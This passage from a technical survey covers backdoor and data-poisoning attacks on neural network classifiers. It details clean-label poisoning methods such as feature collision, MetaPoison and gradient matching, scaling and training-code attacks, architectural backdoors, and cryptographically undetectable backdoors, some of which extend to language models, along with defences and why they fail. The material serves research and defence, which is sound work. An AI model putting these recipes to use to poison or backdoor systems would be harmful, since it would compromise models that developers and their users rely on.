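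The formula for the best possible classifier suggests that the number of poisoned images should matter most when the trigger is very rare in ordinary data, and their share of the dataset should matter most when the trigger is common. Suppose the attacker poisons 500 images and the dataset grows from 50,000 to 5 million. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, every marked image is still labelled t. But if one clean image in 1,000 carries the mark, the number of naturally marked images from classes other than t grows from 45 to 4,500, and the fraction of all marked images from those classes that are labelled t falls from 91.7 to 10 percent.

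Adding clean data can even help the attacker. If every training image has the mark and the label t, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy by always predicting t, without using the mark. Adding clean images with other labels makes the mark useful for predicting t. The correctly labelled warped images in Nguyen and Tran's attack had a similar role, since they trained the network to respond to a specific warp.

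Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so image classifiers may behave differently. Even so, given their result, a low poisoning rate is weak evidence of safety. A developer estimating the risk also needs to consider how many examples are poisoned, how rare the trigger is, and what the clean data contain.

### Searching for a class that is too easy to reach

A defender who has only the trained model does not know the trigger or the target class. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, looks for signs of both. As Nguyen and Tran explain, it treats each class in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any clean image to that class. This is in effect a targeted universal attack on every class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

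In a classifier without a backdoor, the patch usually has to be large enough to overwrite the image. Nguyen and Tran found that the patch for "airplane" was even shaped like an airplane. In a classifier with a backdoor, the patch only has to imitate the trigger. Neural Cleanse measures how far the smallest patch departs from the others and flags a possible backdoor if the score is above 2.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger acts like a patch, one small pattern that works on every image. Nguyen and Tran's warping attack scored below 2 on all four datasets, but this depended on training with correctly labelled images that had other warps. Without those images, the network learned a few scattered pixel patterns that the warping leaves behind, and Neural Cleanse found these easily. The input-dependent and label-only attacks also scored below 2, since neither uses a patch-like trigger.

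Other defences look for different signs of a backdoor:

- STRIP mixes an incoming image with several others. If the prediction stays the same every time, a trigger may be responsible.
- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, because they may exist only to detect the trigger.
- Spectral signatures compare the network's internal representations of the training images and look for a group that stands apart.

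The warping attack evaded all three. STRIP, for instance, mixes images, which breaks the warp, so it detects nothing unusual. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that many classic defences work against reusable patches but are less effective against triggers that depend on the input.

A search for ordinary adversarial examples can also miss a backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack caused many errors, but the backdoor's target class was among the least frequent predictions. With the warping backdoor, it made up only 1.03 percent of the results. Most images are not near the region that the trigger leads to, so a tester has to run a separate targeted attack toward each class to explore it.

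### Removing the trigger

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by training the network further on a small set of clean images. Wang and colleagues tested a strong version of this defence, called feature shift tuning, using a clean set 2 percent the size of the training data. On CIFAR-10 with 1 percent poisoning, it reduced the fixed mark's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Their own attack still succeeded on 79.4 percent of images, while clean accuracy fell from 90.6 to 87.1 percent.

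They attribute the difference to the generator having moved the triggered images away from the clean ones, since further training on clean images corrects the classifier mainly on similar inputs. The attack was less persistent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 43.3 percent success after the defence. Its persistence also depends on the quality of the attacker's own model. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a milder form of further training, success after the defence fell from 78.7 to 12.9 percent when the attacker had designed the trigger with a much smaller network.

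Xu and colleagues tested nine newer defences against their label-only attack. Its success rate averaged 87.0 percent across them, compared with 11.0 percent for the fixed mark. Six defences left the rate at 100 percent. The most effective one, which checks whether an image's prediction changes as its pixel values are scaled up, reduced it to 23.9 percent.

Defenders usually judge a repair by whether the known trigger still works. According to Abad and colleagues, this test is not enough, because other changes may activate the same backdoor. They average the network's internal features over clean images and over triggered ones, and call the difference between the two averages the backdoor direction. For each image, they then use a version of PGD to find an alternative trigger, a small change that raises the probability of t and moves the features in this direction.

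They applied two published repair methods to CIFAR-10 classifiers with four kinds of backdoor:

| Repair method | Success of the original trigger | Success of alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

A classifier that ignores the trigger would score about 10 percent by this measure, so both methods had nearly removed the original trigger's effect. In another test, the defender knew the trigger and trained the network on triggered images with correct labels. This also stopped most of the original triggers from working, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

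The results show that a failed trigger does not prove that a classifier is safe. They are weaker evidence that the alternative triggers use the backdoor, because targeted PGD can often reach a chosen class even in a classifier that nobody has poisoned. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, targeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 and no guidance from the backdoor direction reached the target class t on 97 to 99 percent of images for three of the four backdoors.

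Abad and colleagues offer some evidence for a shared mechanism. When they moved the features of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction, the average probability of t rose from about 7 percent to nearly 100 percent. Their alternative triggers also moved the features further in this direction than plain PGD did, but the search rewards that movement. A fairer test would run the same search on matching classifiers that were never poisoned. The researchers found that the original triggers had no effect on such classifiers, but they did not report searching for alternative triggers there. If the search succeeded equally often on unpoisoned classifiers, the remaining weakness would be ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples instead of a surviving backdoor.

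### Backdoors that resemble natural features

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, usually by treating them as outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect them in general, because without assumptions about what the clean data look like, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

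Suppose 500 photographs of ships carry the same picture agency's logo, and no other images do. A classifier may learn to predict "ship" from the logo. An attacker could have added the logo as a clean-label trigger, or the agency might specialise in ships. The images and labels are identical in both cases, so no algorithm that sees only these data can tell which explanation is right. A defender needs outside information, such as where the photographs came from.

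Relabelled images give the defender more evidence, since a person can see that a marked dog is not a ship. But this too requires knowledge from outside the dataset about what dogs and ships look like. Without it, an algorithm can detect only that a group of images share a feature and a label. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's predictions to find wrong labels. The model was as confident in the labels of the poisoned images as in those of many clean ones, so CleanLab did not separate them.

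Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on some assumption, stated or not. Neural Cleanse assumes a small patch, and outlier methods assume that poisoned images stand apart. Their own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under that assumption, they prove guarantees for an algorithm that finds the poisoned examples, and they report that it works well in practice. The assumption is plausible for a fixed mark, which networks learn quickly. It is less certain for a trigger like BppAttack's, which had almost no effect when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned. However, a trigger that weak is of little use to the attacker.

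*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in classifiers trained on clean data. In one unpoisoned VGG-16 network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels worked as a trigger, at a fifth of the size of the planted trigger it was compared with. A search for classes that are unusually easy to reach may therefore flag a model that nobody poisoned. An attacker can still exploit the natural trigger it finds, but the trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. The search can also miss a planted backdoor, since *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor and leave it looking exactly like one without.

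## Poisoned training data that needs no trigger

A backdoor is useless to an attacker who can't add the trigger to the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but can send messages to people whose mailboxes supply the filter's training data. This kind of poisoning moves the decision boundary during training, so the classifier misclassifies an unaltered input.

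### One problem inside another

The attacker adds or alters a set of training examples P, called poisons, and the developers train on P together with the clean data D. Write L(x, k; w) for the loss L(x, k) when the classifier has weights w. To get one chosen image x* classified as the target class t, the attacker solves

minimise L(x*, t; w(P)) over all allowed P

where w(P) = the weights that minimise the training loss on D and P together

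The second line is ordinary training, which the attacker influences only through P. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* puts other goals in the same form. The attacker takes a set of clean inputs, labels each with the class they want the classifier to predict, and minimises the loss on those labels. Inputs the classifier should still get right keep their true labels. If the attacker doesn't care which errors the classifier makes, they maximise the loss on the true labels instead.

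This two-level problem is hard because changing a pixel in P affects the attacker's loss only through the whole training run. Researchers can work with the problem directly for simple models, as *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) does for a linear classifier, but attackers need shortcuts for deep networks.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the inner problem by working with a network's features, the values φ(x) in the last layer before the logits. Their attack has four steps:

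1. Pick the chosen image x*, such as a fish, and a base image b from the target class, such as a dog.
2. Find the poison p that minimises ‖φ(p) − φ(x*)‖² + β‖p − b‖². The first term brings the poison's features close to the fish's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's.
3. Put p where the developers will collect it. A person who labels it sees a dog and writes "dog".
4. Wait for the developers to train. To classify p as a dog, the classifier has to move its boundary past p, and the fish usually ends up on the dog side too because its features are nearly the same.

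Suppose that x1 and x2 in the running example are features from a frozen network, and the attacker wants the classifier to label the point (3, 2) as B instead of A. The attacker makes an image that people label B but whose features are (3, 2). One training step of size 0.1 on this image, with the constants fixed, changes A's weights from (2, 0) to (1.74, −0.18) and B's from (0, 2) to (0.26, 2.18). The logits at (3, 2) become 4.85 for A and 5.15 for B, so the classifier predicts B. The boundary rotates from x2 = x1 to about x2 = 0.63x1, and a point such as (5, 1) is still classified as A. In a real training run, clean examples of A near (3, 2) would push the boundary back.

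Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network that sorted dogs from fish, with every layer frozen except the last. Developers often adapt pretrained networks this way. In each of 1,099 attacks, all with different target images, a single poisoned image among 1,801 training images made the network misclassify the target. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

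The setup favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights, enough to fit every training example, including the poison. With only two classes, any misclassification produces the class the attacker wants, but the attack also succeeded on all 100 images tested after the researchers added cats as a third class.

A single poison failed when the developers retrained all the layers. Training adjusted the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the chosen image's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons made from different base images, and blended the chosen image into each at 30 percent opacity. With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, a small pretrained CIFAR-10 network classified the chosen bird images as dogs about 60 percent of the time.

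### MetaPoison

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, approximate the inner problem by looking a short way ahead. Starting from a partly trained network with weights w0, they compute two training steps on the poisoned data:

w1 = w0 − α · (gradient of the training loss at w0)

w2 = w1 − α · (gradient of the training loss at w1)

They then adjust the poisons to lower L(x*, t; w2) and repeat. Poisons fitted to one network work poorly on others, so they average over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restart each from random weights.

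In a fine-tuning test modelled on the one by Shafahi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues' attack needed about 25 poisons to succeed 100 percent of the time. They also attacked networks trained from scratch. With 500 poisons, or 1 percent of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 40 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision never succeeded in that setting.

They also tried an untargeted version, with poisons from the chosen image's own class, as when someone submits altered photographs of themselves so that a face recognition system later fails to identify them. It succeeded 100 percent of the time for birds and 95 percent for airplanes. But the attacker poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10, as many images as a whole class contains, so the result can't show how much easier the untargeted goal is.

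### Gradient matching

If the attacker could control labels, they could simply add x* to the training data with the label t. Training would then follow the gradient of L(x*, t; w). Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imitate that gradient with correctly labelled poisons. They take an already trained network, keep its weights fixed, and change the poisons to minimise

1 − cosine similarity of (gradient of L(x*, t; w)) and (sum of the poisons' training gradients)

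Both gradients are with respect to the weights. Feature collision roughly matches the gradients for the last layer, because two examples with the same features and the same label have the same gradient there. Gradient matching covers every layer, which matters when the developers train them all.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step that lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker can align the gradients for only one set of weights, and training passes through many others. In an experiment with ResNet-18, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data.

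On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90 percent of the time against ResNet-18 trained from scratch. MetaPoison reached 42.5 percent and feature collision 1.25 percent. Gradient matching is fast enough for ImageNet, where computing the poisons took less than four GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days. Changing 0.05 percent of the ImageNet training images by at most 8 brightness levels made ResNet-18 predict the attacker's chosen class 80 percent of the time.

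### Other training settings and other images

Attackers rarely know how developers will train a model. Most developers use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images during training. When Geiping and colleagues made poisons without accounting for augmentation, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 32.5 percent. Applying the same random changes while computing the poisons raised the success rate to 91 percent.

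Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that several published attacks depended on unusual settings. With a standard training method and data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92 to 51 percent. The success rate of convex polytope, which surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poisons, fell from 88 to 19 percent. Some supposedly clean-label poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable image of a cat.

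A poison's success also depends on the design of the network it targets. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, with a budget of 8/255, poisons computed by gradient matching on ResNet-18 succeeded 45 percent of the time on that network but only 8 percent on VGG11. Poisons computed on six networks of three designs succeeded 35 percent of the time on VGG11.

Both research teams also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing how it does so. MetaPoison succeeded in more than 15 percent of runs when 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. Gradient matching on ImageNet made the target class the top prediction in one of five runs and put it among the top five predictions in all five runs.

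Targeted poisoning works much better on some images than on others, which an average success rate doesn't show. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images classified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79 percent. The attack succeeded in every trial for about 59 percent of image-class pairs, but in less than 40 percent of trials for 17 percent of them.

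To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each network classified an image correctly over the course of training. The attack succeeded 47 percent of the time for the airplanes that the networks got right most consistently, and 94 percent of the time for those they got right least consistently. Poisoning may not explain the whole difference, because a clean network already gave the target class for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations in the full experiment. Xu and colleagues removed these when comparing target classes, but the 94 percent may include some of them. The measure did not predict success on Tiny ImageNet, where the networks had only 500 training images per class.

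The success rate depends on the target class, as it does in evasion attacks. For pictures of ships, it averaged 67 percent for the hardest target and 93 percent for the easiest. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the network design and the training method, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could expect.

### Favouring or damaging a whole class

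An attacker may want to affect a whole class instead of one image. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) studies two such goals. The first is to make the classifier assign every input to a "supplanter" class. The second is to make it misclassify inputs from one "victim" class while keeping its accuracy on the others.

For the supplanter attack, they take an image from another class, alter it, and label it as the supplanter class. The alteration is the opposite of an evasion attack. It raises the logit of the image's true class and lowers the supplanter's:

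poison = x − ε · sign(gradient of (λ · z(supplanter) − z(true class)))

The perturbation points away from the class that the poisoning is meant to favour, and it makes the network more confident that an image of a frog is a frog. Zhao and Lao reason that a network trained to label such an image "deer" has to move its decision boundary far into the frog region, which affects how it classifies many real frogs.

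Continuing to train a pretrained ImageNet network on a single poison of this kind reduced its accuracy from 75 to 7 percent and moved 86 percent of images from other classes to the supplanter. This is an extreme case because the update included no clean images. In an experiment that mixed clean and poisoned images, the attack moved more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images from other classes to "airplane".

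The victim attack requires images from every class. Zhao and Lao strengthen the true class in all of them, but change the label only for images from the victim class. With trucks as the victim, accuracy on trucks fell by 51 percentage points, while no other class lost more than 5.3 points. Relabelling trucks as airplanes without altering the images lowered accuracy on trucks by only 8 points. Zhao and Lao count any wrong answer for a truck as a success, so the goal is untargeted even though all the poisoned trucks are labelled "airplane".

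These attacks assume much more access than attacks on one image. The attacker sets the labels, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained network on about 1,000 images. In the truck experiment, half of those images were poisoned.

### A general loss of accuracy

The third goal is to make the classifier wrong as often as possible. A small share of poisoned training data can do a lot of damage to simple models, but deep networks are more resistant. Zhao and Lao cite an earlier attack that reduced a deep network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 12 percentage points. Researchers still test direct approaches to the two-level problem mainly on small models. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) has only two convolutional layers.

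Attacks on larger networks usually alter all the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) replaced the two-level problem with an ordinary evasion attack. They trained a network on clean data, used PGD to compute an adversarial version of every training image, and kept the original labels. They then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on clean ones.

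The experiments used both untargeted and targeted PGD. In the targeted version, each class had a fixed target class, so all dog images might be perturbed towards "cat". The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Perturbation of the training images | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
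| Untargeted | 40.1% | 6.3% | 45.1% | 36.6% |
| Targeted | 23.8% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The targeted perturbations did more general damage in three of the four cases, and by far the most on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted PGD pushes images from many classes into a few, so the perturbation carries little information about an image's label. A new network therefore learns from the rest of the image. The targeted attack pushes each class toward its own fixed target class, which makes the perturbation a reliable clue to the label.

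A perturbation can therefore target a specific class even when the attacker only wants to lower accuracy. For example, PGD moves an image of a dog towards "cat", but the label remains "dog". A network trained on many such images learns to associate cat-like patterns with "dog", and it later classifies real cats as dogs. This also explains how accuracy on CIFAR-10 could fall below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Relabelling the untargeted poisons with the classes that the original network assigned to them raised accuracy from 6 to 76 percent, which is consistent with the argument about non-robust features.

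Error-minimising noise can also ruin a dataset. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) contrasts the error-maximising method with this noise, which lowers the training loss on each image and so leaves a network little to learn from the image itself. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, error-minimising noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20 percent.

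Both methods are much less effective if the developers also have clean data. With 10 percent of CIFAR-10 clean and the rest poisoned, accuracy was 85 percent, slightly higher than the 82 percent from training on the clean tenth alone. With half the data clean, accuracy was 92 percent with or without the poisoned half. The poisoned data thus adds almost nothing to training, but it does little to disrupt what the model learns from clean data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that such attacks usually need to alter 100 percent of the training data.

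That requirement makes sabotage difficult, but it suits someone who wants to protect data they publish. A social media company could alter all its users' photographs so that others can't train on them. In a face recognition test by Fowl and colleagues, the perturbations reduced accuracy on the protected people from 86 to 8 percent. Adversarial training can overcome this protection, and it restored accuracy to 83 percent on the fully poisoned CIFAR-10. Six other defences, including blurring the images and adding random noise, left accuracy below 25 percent.

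### Finding the poisons

Accuracy checks reveal a large loss of accuracy but not an attack on one image. Inspecting the data by eye doesn't help much. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of clean-label poisons. Geiping and colleagues found that outlier filters did little better than guessing at detecting gradient-matching poisons. They also tried differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to limit the influence of any one example. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15 percent this way lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

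Han and colleagues' defence starts with 22 CIFAR-10 images that an expert has checked, two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. A separate network measures how similar every other training image is to these 22, and the defence removes the images that most resemble the two poisons. The table compares it with other defences against a gradient matching attack that uses 500 poisons and a budget of 16/255.

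| Defence | Attack success | Images removed | Poisons among them | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 5% | 897 | 480 | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 5% | 20,174 | 60 | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 225 | 39 | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 1,000 | 51 | 89.5% |

The success rates are difficult to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95 to 10 percent. Accuracy also fell by almost 5 points, although losing 225 of 50,000 images should barely affect it. The networks with and without a defence may have been trained differently, which alone could have weakened the attack. The number of poisons each defence found is better evidence, and SAGE found far more than the other defences.

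SAGE's main requirement is the two confirmed poisons, which in these tests came from the class the attacker had altered. A developer who has no reason to suspect an attack won't have them. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows about the defence could try to make the poisons less similar to one another, or more similar to clean images.

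## When the code or the model itself is poisoned

A developer who trains on clean data can still get a compromised classifier, because other people usually wrote the software that handles the data. That software shrinks each image to the size the network accepts, computes the loss during training, and defines the network's layers. Some developers have someone else train the model and receive only the finished product. An attacker can interfere at any of these points.

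### Images that change when they shrink

Photographs are usually larger than a network's input, so the software scales them down first. If s is the scaling function, the prediction is f(s(x)). The attacker looks for an image x that shows one thing at full size and another after scaling. Xiao, Li and colleagues described this attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), and *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates it with a photograph of a sheep that becomes a wolf.

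The simplest scaling method, nearest neighbour, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the smaller image and ignores the rest. When it shrinks an image from 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 2, only 4 of the 16 pixels affect the result, and the other 12 can show anything. For a larger photograph, shrunk from 800 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224, the share that affects the result is only about 10 percent. The attacker puts the wolf in the pixels that will be copied and leaves the sheep in the others.

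The network then receives a picture of a wolf and correctly classifies it as a wolf. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would work even if the network had no adversarial examples. An attacker can also use the attack to hide poisoned training data, since anyone who checks the full-size images won't see a trigger that appears only after scaling.

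This attack does not poison the scaling code. The attacker controls only the input and exploits a known property of a public algorithm, which developers can replace. Quiring and colleagues traced the problem to scaling methods that give pixels unequal weight. Area scaling avoids this by averaging all the pixels in each block. In a block of 16 pixels, changing one pixel from black to white moves the average by only 1/16 of the full range, but with nearest-neighbour scaling it can change the output pixel from black to white.

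*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) explains that developers can also detect the attack by shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) adds that only some of the scaling methods in popular machine learning software are vulnerable by default. An attacker who altered the scaling code itself could make it follow a secret rule that studying the standard algorithms would not reveal.

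### Altered training code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who alters the code that computes the loss. During training, this code creates poisoned examples and adds the loss on them to the ordinary loss, so the network learns its normal task and the backdoor together. The stored training data stay clean, so searching them for poisoned examples does not reveal the attack.

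Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. It still produced backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, including some triggered by a single pixel or a physical object. One kind of backdoor switched a model to a hidden task that violates people's privacy, and another needed no change to the input at all. The researchers also showed how the attack could evade the defences known in 2020 and proposed new ones.

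Reading the code should in principle expose the change, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that loss code is hard to audit and test. The review also describes this kind of backdoor as having the most potential victims, because many developers may use the same low-level code.

### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's architecture is its layers and the connections between them, without the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) drew attention to backdoors in the architecture. In these backdoors, added or rewired operations produce the response to the trigger, rather than anything the network learns.

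Retraining changes a network's weights but not its operations, so a backdoor built into the operations can survive it. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that such backdoors persist when developers clean the data, reset the weights or retrain on clean data. A developer who copies only a network's design and trains it with trusted code and data can still inherit the backdoor, so the defender has to examine the design itself.

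Large services often process several users' inputs in one batch. Besides causing wrong predictions, the architectural backdoors described in the survey can leak or manipulate the outputs of other users in the same batch.

### A trainer with a secret key

The strongest results concern an attacker who trains the whole model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

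The trainer produces a two-class classifier f and a key k. The attacker's function A(x; k) slightly changes an input x to reverse the prediction. In a version for models that output a score between −1 and 1, the attacker chooses which end of the range the score moves to.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the size of the problem. The definition also guarantees that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one, since a drop in accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

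The paper distinguishes two levels of inspection:

- Black-box undetectability means that an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot find the backdoor.
- White-box undetectability means that an inspector cannot find it even with the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a white-box inspector can run every black-box test as well. The 2022 paper has three main constructions:

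| Model | Undetectable to | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Black-box inspectors | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier feature networks (one hidden layer of cosines) | White-box inspectors | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks (one hidden layer) | White-box inspectors | The planted clique problem is hard |

The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output; otherwise, the original classifier does.

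An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature. In a simpler version that uses a secret n-bit checksum, an input passes by chance with probability 2^(−n), and the attacker has to change at most n + 1 values to make it pass. The paper suggests a value such as n = 2,048, which would mean changing at most about 1.4 percent of the values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing many altered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. An inspector who reads the model's code may notice the signature checker, but still can't find an input that activates it.

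Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The researchers proved that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent cannot change its weights.

The white-box constructions use networks with random features, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look random to any efficient inspector but contain a hidden pattern that someone with the key can exploit.

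In the Fourier version, the attacker's function is A(x) = x + k, so the key k is a universal perturbation. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to find k, then add it to other inputs. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

The lattice assumption is that no efficient algorithm can always find approximately shortest steps between points in regular grids with many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

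In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found an asymptotically much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. Anthropic found no improvement against unstructured lattices. The Fourier backdoor relies on the hardness of lattice problems in general, so this attack does not undermine it.

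### Why passing a test does not prove robustness

Suppose an honest training algorithm always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples within a certain budget, and an undetectable backdoor exists for this algorithm. The backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example near every input. A test that reliably distinguished robust classifiers from vulnerable ones would therefore detect the backdoor. Since no efficient algorithm can do that, no efficient test can reliably prove robustness.

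For example, PGD would fail to find the signature backdoor in an otherwise robust classifier, because activating it without the key requires forging a signature. The tester would report an attack success rate of zero, even though the key holder could change the prediction on every input.

The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness. A correct procedure can never certify the backdoored classifier, because that classifier isn't robust. If the procedure regularly certified honest classifiers, the difference would expose the backdoor. So if an undetectable backdoor of this kind exists, no correct and efficient procedure can regularly certify the honest classifiers either.

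The 2022 paper proves that a backdoor in any kind of model can be undetectable to testers who can only query it. When testers can also read the weights, the proof covers only the two kinds of network with one hidden layer. A certification method that examines a deep network's weights could still work, because the signature construction does not hide its checker from such a method.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a further weakness in the Fourier construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the planted ones. The same search must work about as often on honestly trained networks, or it could be used to detect the backdoor. Honestly trained Fourier networks must therefore already be vulnerable, so the key gives the trainer little extra power.

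A client could instead ask the trainer to prove that it ran the training as agreed. The proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the algorithm and data. The client could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one of them needs to be honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* notes that such proofs take much more computation than the training itself. They also help less when the client relies on the trainer's expertise and has no agreed algorithm to check against.

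### Deeper networks

Later researchers have tried to extend white-box undetectability beyond networks with one hidden layer. Kalavasis and colleagues covered arbitrary neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code does not reveal how it works. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls this technique still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models must contain scrambled programs, unlike ordinary networks.

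*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* instead applies the approach behind the ReLU construction to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers. It describes an earlier backdoor for language models that no efficient search can activate, even with access to the weights, although an inspector might still detect that the model has been altered.

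Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish a tampered model from a clean one, because their distributions differ by only about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing 150,528 values into 1,000 gives a difference of 0.08. If tampered and clean models were equally likely, the inspector would identify which kind they had at most 54 percent of the time.

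The trainer can use this backdoor's secret to change any input greatly while barely changing the output, the reverse of an ordinary evasion attack. This could help someone get an altered input past a detector. If standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the secret can efficiently find changes that work nearly as well, and the trainer's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network's internal representation of an ankle boot was closer to that of its altered version than to that of another boot.

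The trainer could also use the secret honestly, by revealing it to prove that they trained the model, since nobody else could have computed it.

### Secrets that labels cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison the training data may be unable to hide a backdoor this well. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies triggers that follow a rule, such as a particular writing style. Blocking individual examples does not stop these attacks, so the defender has to work out the rule.

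If the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the backdoor works only if the training procedure can learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot build a working backdoor this way from a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

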